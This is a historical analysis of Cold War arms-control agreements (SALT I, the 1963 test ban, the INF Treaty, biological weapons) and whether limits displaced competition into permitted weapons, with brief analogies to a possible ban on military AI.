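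*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how the White House defended these terms. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the missiles SALT allowed had about 5,900 warheads on the American side and 3,700 on the Soviet side. The comparison held only if the Soviets deployed no MIRVs, and the American figure may include warheads the United States had not yet fitted.

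| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers allowed | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, before permitted increases | 656 | 740 |
| Missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Missile-defence sites allowed | 2 | 2 |
| Warheads on permitted missiles, by Haig's count | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |
| Limits on warheads, bombers and cruise missiles | None | None |

Both countries could also replace old missiles with better ones. This mattered most for the Soviet Union, whose missiles had far more throw weight (the payload a missile can lift) and so could carry more warheads, or heavier ones.

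A cap on launchers does less to prevent a first strike once missiles carry several independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at every enemy silo in case one fails. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice what it has. With eight warheads per missile, it needs only 250 and keeps 750 in reserve. Whichever side fires first can then destroy most of the other's land-based force, even though neither has added a launcher.

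### Missile defence and the case for MIRVs

The American MIRV programme grew partly out of fear of Soviet missile defences. Each MIRV missile releases several warheads for the defender to shoot down, so enough missiles will exhaust any supply of interceptors. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965. Kieninger writes that the Soviet defences around Moscow triggered it, but also that the Soviets began building them in the summer of 1966, so Washington must have been responding to defences it expected as well as to ones it could see. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT, recalled a second reason for the programme, that MIRVs were a cheap way to multiply the force.

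The ABM Treaty largely removed the first reason. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, one to protect the capital and the other a missile field. Two hundred interceptors could not stop an attack by thousands of warheads. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, some American officials and outside experts had argued in the winter of 1970–71 that strict limits on defences would relieve both sides of the pressure to build more missiles to overcome them.

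By this logic MIRVs and missile defences were complements, so a limit on defences should have made MIRVs less attractive. Nixon's advisers saw the connection, and according to Kieninger the White House resisted a complete ban on defences partly because MIRVs would then have been hard to keep. The United States eventually accepted tight limits on defences but kept its MIRVs, because they still let it aim at two or three times as many targets from its existing silos.

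### The ban that Smith wanted

Smith was also director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and in the spring of 1969 he proposed to "stop where we are". Both countries would freeze their launchers and give up missile defences, MIRVs and tests of new missiles. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for June 1969 record his estimate that 79 per cent of American ICBMs would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze, compared with 44 per cent without an agreement.

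A month later Kissinger asked why the United States should prefer a comprehensive agreement to a limited one. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for 17 July 1969, Smith answered that if negotiators leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and may fool yourself into thinking you have achieved something. He also argued that if an agreement bans all new missiles, any new missile is a warning of cheating, whereas under a partial agreement a country can hide violations among its legal activities.

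A ban on MIRVs had to come early to be enforceable. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but a finished missile with MIRVs looks the same from the outside as one without them. Once a country had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them, only inspectors who examined the missiles could confirm that it had not deployed any. Smith asked how much secret design data the United States would have to reveal under such "screwdriver" inspections. John McCloy, a veteran arms-control adviser, recalled that Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission had been reluctant to admit inspectors, and that Soviet refusals had spared Washington the decision. A state that wanted to ban a type of military software would face a similar deadline, since a trained and tested program is much easier to hide than a missile.

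By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman ICBMs and planned 21 more over the following year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970. A test ban in 1969 could therefore have kept both countries from developing a working system, but a year later it would have stopped only the Soviet Union.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban on principle. Their representative, Major General Royal Allison, told the June meeting that it meant controlling technology, which was "neither feasible nor desirable". Smith replied that controlling technology was the purpose of arms control, and that without it the race could continue and might even cost more. The Chiefs also distrusted a moratorium with an adversary they considered unpredictable. Laird, the defence secretary, accepted in June 1969 that a ban would serve American interests, but changed his position in September,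 arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough to do without MIRVs.

Nixon's simpler objection was that the United States led in MIRVs. In October 1969 he called them the only issue "we really want to hold the line on", and he forbade Smith to raise them when the talks began. But the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Edward Brooke that called for an immediate halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons.

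In April 1970 the White House offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. The American proposal would have let the United States, which had nearly finished its tests, build MIRVs and store them. The Soviet proposal would have given the Soviet Union, which had not started flight tests, time to catch up. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the American offer to be refused. McCloy, by then chairman of the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that the offer almost ensured a new round of competition.

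Kieninger treats it as unresolved whether Moscow would have accepted a serious offer in 1969, because Nixon never let Smith propose the freeze to the Soviets. In July Smith had heard that Soviet officials were saying a MIRV test ban could come quickly, but he thought the reports were probably idle talk. Neither delegation mentioned MIRVs at Helsinki that autumn. The Soviets had rejected a freeze on launchers in 1964 because it would have kept them behind. A test ban in 1969 would have been more favourable to them, since it would have halted an American programme close to success while theirs was still at an early stage. They also wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences, so a package that banned both might have appealed to them. Still, American intelligence had already seen signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, and nobody knows whether Soviet designers would have given it up. Moscow would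 almost certainly have refused inspections, so a ban would have had to rely on satellites and radar, which American intelligence officials thought were sufficient for monitoring tests.

### Warheads after 1972

On 15 June 1972, three weeks after the signing, Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Interim Agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage". He was confident the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

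The Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. They then added about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs. At that pace, their total would have grown from Haig's 3,700 to roughly 5,500 by 1977, when the agreement was due to expire. Kissinger's forecast was narrowly right on these rough figures, which exclude any MIRVs on Soviet submarines.

Over the longer term, the outlook was worse for the United States. Six years of such growth would have added 3,000 Soviet warheads by the start of 1980. If each of the roughly 1,600 Soviet ICBMs of 1972 carried one warhead, the ICBM force alone would then have had about 4,600. Some intelligence projections went as high as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, which would have required more than twice the actual pace.

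Warhead counts also exaggerated the American advantage. Defence secretary James Schlesinger told Kissinger in August 1974 that a lead in MIRVs meant little if the missiles lacked accuracy and throw weight. The Poseidon missile on American submarines carried MIRVs, but its warheads were too small and inaccurate to destroy a Soviet silo. The new Soviet ICBMs were large, and their guidance was improving. According to the Defense Department, a couple of hundred accurate ones could destroy the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

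That danger was real in theory, but American officials disagreed about how imminent it was. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs thought a strike on the Minuteman silos with the existing Soviet heavy missile would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The Air Force, which operated the silos, considered the threat grossly exaggerated. Analysts on Kissinger's staff pointed out that American submarines could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed.

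Kissinger was nevertheless worried within a year of the signing. In March 1973 he told a colleague that equally good MIRVs on both sides "just makes it a first strike world again". Two months later he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it already had. Brezhnev refused. In private Kissinger called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it, and a record of a September 1973 meeting (National Security Archive, 1973) shows that he expected another refusal. At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two countries agreed that each could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The MIRV cap was well above what the Soviets had deployed in their first year, and it did not limit the total number of warheads.

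### The return of the cruise missile

Ballistic missiles replaced cruise missiles as long-range nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. In June 1972, within a month of SALT I, the Pentagon proposed developing a new cruise missile for submarines. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, calls the announcement abrupt because American strategic weapons normally went through years of debate first.

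The new missile was slow, at about 530 miles an hour, but very hard to detect because it flew below 200 feet and looked about as large as a seagull on radar. It navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps. To make the maps, satellites surveyed strips of land along the route, and technicians divided each strip into squares and recorded the average height of each square. When the missile crossed a strip, a radar altimeter measured the height of the ground, and a small computer matched the readings to the map and corrected the missile's course. The computer could hold maps of up to 20 strips. Huisken expected the missile to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. Tests had reached ranges of more than 2,000 miles.

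The cruise missile's two sponsors, Laird and the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, had different reasons for wanting it. Laird believed that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority, and recommended the missile along with faster work on the Trident submarine missile to show that the United States would keep up. Foster worried that Soviet air defences might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads, and wanted a low-flying weapon as a backup. Huisken finds neither argument well defined or convincing.

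The United States also wanted a cruise missile to bargain with. The Soviets already had naval cruise missiles and had refused to discuss them early in SALT I. American officials concluded that the Soviets would have little reason to change their minds until the United States had something similar to trade. By early 1975 the Soviets were deeply concerned about the American missile, and it had become a major issue in the talks on a second treaty. But by then the American armed forces and the European allies were finding uses for it, and American negotiators found it increasingly hard to offer limits on it.

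The cruise missile developed from one weapon into three versions with the same engine and guidance. In 1976 the Pentagon gave the submarine version a new role in any future European war, and the next year it began a ground-launched version for Europe. The third version, for B-52 bombers, became central to American strategy after President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber.

The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, only partly limited these weapons. It set a combined limit of 1,320 on launchers with MIRVs and bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles, and no more than 1,200 of these could be ballistic missiles. A protocol barred both countries until the end of 1981 from deploying ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, but it did not stop the United States from developing them.

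The American cruise missile programme is a likelier cause of the Soviet one than the treaty's counting rules, though the rules may have encouraged the Soviets to build more. Huisken thought the rules virtually guaranteed that the Soviets would modernise their bombers and eventually arm them with cruise missiles, since a country that relied on ballistic missiles alone would leave 120 of its permitted places unused. But the rules took shape in September 1977, and he estimates that Moscow had committed itself to air-launched cruise missiles in 1975 or 1976. American officials disclosed in February 1979 that the Soviets had tested one over about 750 miles.

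### Did the treaty cause it, or fail to stop it?

The Defense Department's history says SALT made the arms race worse because it set high ceilings, did not limit MIRVs and explicitly allowed both sides to modernise. Kieninger says the Interim Agreement forced the Nixon administration to put more resources into strategic weapons. Both statements conflate two claims. One is that the limit on launchers pushed effort into MIRVs and cruise missiles, which would be displacement. The other is that SALT did not restrict a competition already under way.

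For American MIRVs, the evidence strongly favours the second claim. Johnson had approved the programme more than seven years before SALT I, and flight tests began in August 1968, 15 months before the talks. The United States had also stopped adding ICBMs by 1968, at 1,054, the same number the agreement later allowed, so the ceiling could not have freed much money or many engineers for other work. The agreement could still have strengthened the political case for MIRVs, as Haig's letter suggests, because officials defending the higher Soviet ceilings could point to the American lead in warheads.

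It is more plausible that SALT pushed the Soviet Union toward multiple warheads. The Soviets were still building silos rapidly when the agreement stopped them, which gave them a reason to put more warheads on each missile. But American officials had foreseen Soviet MIRVs well before any limit existed. In 1969 Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could fit eight warheads to each of their heavy SS-9 missiles. With 400 such missiles they would have 3,200 warheads, about three for every American ICBM silo. That forecast roughly indicates what the Soviets might have built without SALT, and it is not obviously smaller than what they built with it. The limit may have affected how fast they added warheads, but we would need Soviet records to know.

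The case that SALT redirected the race is stronger for the cruise missile than for MIRVs, because the missile was proposed so soon after the agreement and no ceiling covered it. But American designers had returned to the idea in 1971 or early 1972, before the signing, and neither Laird's reason nor Foster's depended on the cap on launchers. Only the bargaining motive depended on SALT. The United States started the weapon partly to have something to trade, so the negotiations added to the competition even if the limits did not. A government that expected talks on military AI might likewise start or enlarge a programme to bargain with.

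Kieninger's main conclusion is that keeping MIRVs out of the agreement was self-defeating, because Nixon and Kissinger expected a lasting American advantage but instead gave the Soviets, who had bigger missiles, a chance to overtake the United States. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, sees the same events as more deliberate and treats the pursuit of American advantage as a central purpose of the talks. In War on the Rocks, Maurer ties the strategy to the end of American superiority in numbers, which led the United States to seek an advantage in quality.

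The two accounts are compatible, since a government can pursue a bad policy deliberately. Kissinger's June 1972 testimony is good evidence for Maurer's view of the motive, and his attempts a year later to limit Soviet MIRVs are good evidence for Kieninger's view of the result. As a competitive strategy, SALT I had some success. The American lead in warheads probably lasted through the five years of the agreement, and the United States claimed to be ten years ahead in cruise missiles. At Vladivostok, Brezhnev accepted equal ceilings and dropped a long-standing demand for compensation for American nuclear forces in Europe, though his motives are unclear.

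Much of the disagreement comes from comparing SALT's results with different alternatives. Kieninger compares SALT I with the freeze that Smith proposed in 1969, and by that standard it was a serious failure, if the Soviets would have agreed to the freeze. But with no agreement at all, the Soviets would probably have developed MIRVs anyway and had more silos to put them in.

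## When did a ban move the competition, and when did it end it?

The Washington treaty and SALT I are famous partly because rivals kept competing in weapons the agreements did not limit, so these two cases alone would exaggerate how often limits shift effort to other weapons. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, and the renunciation of biological weapons around 1970 had more varied results. The same three questions apply to each: did something else serve the same purpose, was it already under way, and did total effort fall?

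### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Burr and Montford (2003) trace the exemption to a long dispute over inspections in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT), but only 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Underground tests can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites on Soviet soil. They first asked for 20 visits a year and later considered eight to ten enough, while the Soviets offered two or three. Exempting underground tests removed the need for visits, according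 to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and negotiators then finished in 12 days.

The averages below come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which lists tests by year. Both countries paused testing from November 1958 to September 1961.

| Period | US tests a year | US underground tests a year | Soviet tests a year | Soviet underground tests a year |
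|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 53 | 34 | 69 | 1 |
| 1951–62, including the pause | 25 | 7 | 18 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1964–71 | 42 | 42 | 17 | 17 |

After the treaty, testing rose in both countries compared with 1951–58 but fell compared with 1961–62, when both were making up for the pause. Compared with the 12-year average, which evens out these differences, American testing rose by about 70 per cent and Soviet testing fell by about a tenth. Because underground tests cost more, the Soviets may still have spent at least as much on testing as before.

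The United States had largely moved its testing underground before it signed the treaty. It carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any later year. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty, compared with 136 atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962. It then conducted nine underground tests in 1964 and 18 in 1966. This is unusually clear evidence that the treaty moved Soviet testing underground, because the underground programme barely existed before atmospheric tests were banned.

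Moving the tests underground greatly reduced the danger to health. The two superpowers set off 117 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere in 1962 and none after the treaty. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by American health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China, however, ignored the treaty and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that American and Soviet underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders. Still, most of the danger came from exploding bombs in the atmosphere, so the treaty could reduce it without reducing the effort that went into testing.

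The Partial Test Ban Treaty did much less to slow work on warheads. After 1963, the United States carried out 683 underground tests and the Soviet Union 494, though some were for civilian purposes such as excavation. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both countries develop weapons by making underground tests routine. That is true compared with a complete ban, which many supporters had wanted. Without a treaty, both countries would probably have kept testing in the open air, where it was cheaper. The treaty may still have delayed a complete ban, because it calmed the public fear of fallout that had pushed governments to negotiate. The United States signed a comprehensive treaty only in 1996 and has not ratified it.

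Governments also hurried to test before limits took effect. American tests rose from 32 in 1957 to 77 in 1958, and all three nuclear powers held last-minute tests before the pause that autumn. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) records a series of high-yield American tests in March 1976. At the end of that month, the superpowers agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons. AI developers who saw a ban coming might likewise rush to finish large training runs.

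### The missile ban of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets were to eliminate 683 missiles with more than 1,565 warheads, and the Americans 364 missiles with one warhead each. According to the president's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* to the Senate, both sides also had to eliminate the launchers and specialised support equipment. This left less to convert to other uses than in 1922, when unfinished battlecruisers could be turned into aircraft carriers.

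In September 1987, American and NATO officials expected pressure to build more and better ship- and aircraft-launched missiles, which the treaty still allowed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaty to Bring Pressure for New NATO Arms*. NATO planned to deter a Soviet invasion by threatening nuclear strikes of increasing power and range, and the treaty removed one of those steps. Officials thought that cruise missiles launched from ships and aircraft could partly restore it, along with a longer-range version of Lance, a short-range land-based missile. They also worried that new missiles might set off protests like those of 1983. West Germany disliked Lance because it could hit only targets in East or West Germany.

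At first, the navy's existing nuclear cruise missiles could attack some of the sites once assigned to the banned missiles, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tomorrow's Fleet* noted around 1990. The United States was also developing SRAM T, a short-range nuclear missile for fighter aircraft. *Reductions without Regret* (Swegle and Tincher, 2013) recounts that by 1991 it was years late and at double its planned cost.

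Then the Cold War ended. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush cancelled SRAM T, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *US Navy* (1991) describes as the only American programme then modernising tactical nuclear weapons. Bush also withdrew about 1,300 nuclear artillery shells and 850 Lance missiles, and ordered ashore the navy's nuclear cruise missiles, whose retirement the United States announced in 2010. Within four years of the treaty, the United States had abandoned or put into storage most of the substitutes that officials had named. The treaty was only part of the reason, since Bush made the cuts voluntarily, in response to lower tension and tight budgets. If the rivalry had continued, the officials' forecast might well have come true.

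Russia later built the kind of weapon the treaty still allowed. In October 2015 its warships on the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, more than 1,500 kilometres away. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2015), a specialist website, notes that the treaty would have prohibited the same missile on a land launcher. A year later Russia sent two small warships with Kalibrs to the Baltic, according to CSIS's *3M-14 Kalibr (SS-N-30A)*.

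Russia would probably have wanted a missile like Kalibr even without the INF Treaty. It first used Kalibr in combat almost 28 years after the treaty was signed. By then the United States had shown how useful such weapons were, firing more than 800 conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The treaty's limits more plausibly explain why Russia put long-range missiles on small ships in inland waters.

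Access to legal substitutes also failed to keep Russia within the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, if the American accusations are right. The *Milestones* series, a State Department history, describes the treaty as the first between the United States and the Soviet Union to require extensive verification, including intrusive inspections. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that from 2014 the State Department reported each year that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen argued that Russia had no military need for this missile, because its sea- and air-launched missiles, which the treaty allowed, could reach the same targets. Russian planners may have disagreed, since launchers on lorries are cheaper than ships and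 easier to hide.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States withdrew. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* covers events up to Russia's Oreshnik missiles in Belarus. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry warned that American land-based missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic stability, according to *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Interest in land-based missiles had persisted despite more than 30 years of legal alternatives. The treaty also did not bind other countries. According to Swegle and Tincher, those that had missiles of similar range or were developing them by 2013 included China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea.

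### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the American programme had just succeeded after 25 years of work. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but continued defensive research.

There is little sign that the United States replaced its biological weapons programme with work on another weapon. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that the president's National Security Council overwhelmingly considered biological weapons unnecessary, and that Nixon turned the research centre at Fort Detrick over to cancer research. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's legacy, but other evidence fits its account. Chemical weapons were the nearest substitute, and the United States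 made no new lethal ones between 1969 and 1987. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had little need for a replacement.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

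The secret Soviet biological weapons programme was cheating rather than displacement, because the effort stayed in the banned field. Vaccine production and defensive research were legal and used much of the same equipment, so a state could hide a weapons programme among them. The American withdrawal may have made cheating more attractive, since a secret Soviet programme no longer had an American one to compete with. The equivalent under a ban on general AI would be a hidden training run. A state that cheated this way would have less reason to move its best researchers and chips into drones.

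### The five cases compared

| Limit | Purpose of what it limited | Was a substitute ready? | Could rivals check compliance? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Winning control of the sea | Partly; cruisers were weaker and carriers experimental | Yes for battleships; less easily for the smaller ships limited later | Navies built cruisers up to the size limit and converted some hulls into carriers, but built less than they had planned |
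| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Developing warheads | Yes in the United States; barely in the Soviet Union | Yes, from a distance | The superpowers moved all their tests underground and ended most of their fallout |
| SALT I, 1972 | Delivering nuclear warheads | Yes; American MIRVs were ready and Soviet ones were close to testing | Yes for launchers; no for the number of warheads inside a missile | Warheads multiplied, largely under plans older than the agreement |
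| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Mass killing, and deterring it | Yes; nuclear weapons already deterred attack | No | The United States stopped without an evident shift; the Soviet Union cheated |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Nuclear strikes within a region such as Europe | Yes; missiles on ships and aircraft | Yes, with inspections | The United States dropped most substitutes after the Cold War; Russia later built sea-launched missiles and, by the American account, a banned one |

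Much of the competition moved elsewhere when rivals still wanted what the restricted activity gave them and had another good way to get it. Nuclear weapons designers could learn much of the same from underground tests as from atmospheric ones, so testing continued. Heavy cruisers, by contrast, could not do a battleship's job, and their tonnage was much smaller than that of the battleships navies had planned.

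A ready substitute was not enough by itself to move the competition. The United States had several substitutes after 1987 and gave most of them up when its rivalry with Moscow eased. In 1969 its existing nuclear weapons were a sufficient substitute, so it did not need to add any. A ban on general AI between states that still expected to fight each other would, in this respect, be closer to the test ban than to either of these cases.

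Good verification doesn't stop states from shifting to permitted weapons. It may even increase the shift, because a state that cannot cheat has to use a permitted weapon or go without. Negotiators can also leave an activity legal because a ban on it would be hard to verify. They exempted underground nuclear tests in 1963 because they could not agree on inspections, and SALT I counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. Both times, competition continued where it was hardest to check. Compute thresholds would similarly favor small military models, which are harder to find than large training runs.

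The harm from displacement depended on what had made the original activity dangerous. Fallout came from explosions in the open air, so moving the tests underground removed most of it. But the shift to MIRVs made a first strike more tempting. We therefore can't tell much about whether a ban makes people safer from how much effort it displaces.

Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly. The comparison uses four conditions: whether the weapon still mattered to the rivals, whether a substitute was ready, whether others could check compliance, and whether the rivalry continued. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The cases are also not independent, because four involve the same two superpowers. Those superpowers often responded differently to the same ban, so a ban's terms alone cannot explain the result.

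Governments also choose which weapons to limit. Some of these five cases limited weapons that governments could replace, and may exaggerate how much effort would shift elsewhere after a ban on something irreplaceable. Others limited weapons that governments no longer needed, and may understate the effect of banning something governments value. It is hard to know which way the record is biased overall. Battleships, warheads and missiles also had almost no civilian buyers, whereas companies build general AI mainly to sell it. The cases are therefore a better guide to how defence ministries would respond to a ban than to how AI companies would.

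## What were militaries given for accepting arms control?

A treaty can lead to more weapons of the kinds it permits, even before it takes effect. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve an American treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president who is short of votes may win some by offering a side payment, which is a concession on another matter, such as a promise of weapons or research that the treaty does not cover.

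Side payments can cause displacement even when two weapons serve separate purposes, because a senator can demand more of one weapon in return for a vote to ban the other. The contest formula predicts no displacement in this case.

### Why a dove pays more

According to an old saying in American politics, only Nixon, a known anti-communist, could go to China. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove could have gone too, but that the "ticket would have been more expensive". A president usually knows better than most senators whether a rival will keep its side of a treaty. A hawk's signature reassures the Senate because a hawk would sign only if the cuts were safe. A strong dove wants to cut military spending whatever the rival does, and so might sign an unsafe treaty as readily as a safe one.

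The dovish president therefore needs an endorser, a senator who knows as much as the president and whom colleagues trust on defence. Such specialists tend to be hawkish. They may think that the treaty cuts too much even if the rival complies, and they can demand concessions in return for their support. Other senators can still learn from an endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it. A hawk would demand far more to back an unsafe treaty than a safe one, so moderate concessions suggest that the treaty is safe.

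Suppose a dovish president's treaty cuts military effort by 10 units, but the endorser will accept a net cut of at most 6. The president must then add 4 units elsewhere. A more moderate president, whom the Senate trusts without an endorser, might win approval for a cut of 8 without adding any. The dove's treaty makes a larger initial cut but leaves more military effort in place. If the endorser also wants to deny the president a political victory, the acceptable net cut might fall to 5, and the president would have to add 5 units. Kreps and colleagues call this added effort the ratification premium, and expect it to grow as the two American parties move further apart.

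Concessions for supporting arms control usually take the form of defence spending, which a senator can justify as making the treaty safer. A senator who backed a nuclear treaty in return for a new motorway would look corrupt and could hardly make that argument.

Kreps and colleagues test the theory on two pairs of treaties, SALT I and II and two later agreements with Russia. In each pair, a Republican president won approval easily and a Democrat had to offer much more. Two pairs are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effects of everything else that changed between treaties. The theory also leaves out what presidents give the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whose support a treaty generally needs. The table therefore includes concessions to the military as well as to senators.

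| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Main side payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | Underground tests and three other "safeguards" |
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | The Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None; Carter withdrew the treaty | Faster growth in defence spending |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | A programme to maintain warheads without testing them |
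| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | Modernisation of the nuclear arsenal |

### The safeguards of 1963

The Joint Chiefs set out their terms for the Limited Test Ban a week after its signature. They thought that the Soviet Union led in very large warheads and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. Their most serious worry, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, was that "euphoria" would make the West less willing to keep paying for its defence. They would support the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards:

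- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better detection of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

The first safeguard was close to a formal plan for displacement. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, promised the Senate that underground tests would serve as many of the banned tests' purposes as possible. On 10 September Kennedy gave Senate leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on the safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, these assurances were instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and with him the Senate.

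The Press' *Testing by U.S* (1963) reported that defence officials put the cost at $100 million a year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record of an October hearing, *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), gives more detailed figures. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, raised its operating budget for weapons by $94.6 million, or 14 per cent, to $783 million. It added $109.8 million for underground tests and for readiness to test in the atmosphere, and cut $15.1 million from other weapons work. It also asked for $17.9 million for 12 construction projects, including a radiochemistry building and a cafeteria extension.

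These sums left out the Defense Department's share. Representative Craig Hosmer estimated that all four safeguards would cost about $1 billion in capital and $250 million a year to run.

The government would have bought much of this without the treaty. The Commission described the building projects as a continuation of existing programmes. The two departments had already requested about $200 million for testing in that fiscal year, and American testing had largely moved underground before the treaty. Without a treaty, the United States would probably have paid for atmospheric tests too. The clearest addition was the standby force for atmospheric testing, since a country free to test does not need one. The government scaled back this force as underground tests proved useful. President Gerald Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993.

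The other promises lasted longer. Department of Defense records show that the Joint Chiefs sent the defence secretary their 15th report on the safeguards in 1977. The tests also contributed to the next stage of the arms race. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said they had made possible the Poseidon and Minuteman III, the missiles that carried American MIRVs. Without the tests, he said, the country's systems would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske had a programme to defend, but the link is plausible because designers needed to know how warheads would survive nuclear explosions set off by a missile defence.

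The largest concession may have been the exemption for underground tests. Disputes over inspection are the usual explanation. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, a study of the domestic obstacles to arms control, adds that Kennedy wanted a complete ban but could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to back one, and believed the Senate would not approve it without their support.

### Trident and the B-1 after SALT I

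Nixon's main problem in 1972 was inside his own administration, where Laird and the Joint Chiefs made new strategic weapons what Miller calls a "fairly explicit condition" of their support for SALT I. Nixon agreed to invest in Trident, a new missile submarine, and the B-1, a bomber to replace the B-52. A later Nixon budget asked for $1.3 billion for Trident and $500 million for the B-1, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The Air Force hoped to buy 244 of the bombers for $11 billion.

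Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. He had a reason to play down what the military was given in return for his treaty, but the timing supports his claim, at least for Trident, because Nixon had asked for more money for the submarine before the talks ended. In a conversation transcribed by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger told Nixon and Laird that any agreement must preserve the new submarine. The White House was shaping the treaty to allow Trident, so the treaty can hardly have been the reason for building it.

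The talks may have delayed some purchases. In another transcript from the Office of the Historian, Haig told Nixon that certain strategic forces could not go into that year's budget while SALT was under way. If so, some of the spending that followed the treaty had been postponed because of the talks.

The cap on launchers probably did not cause the cruise missile programme, but the bargain over the cap may have helped it get funding. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), Laird and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, based their support for the treaty on programmes that included cruise missiles.

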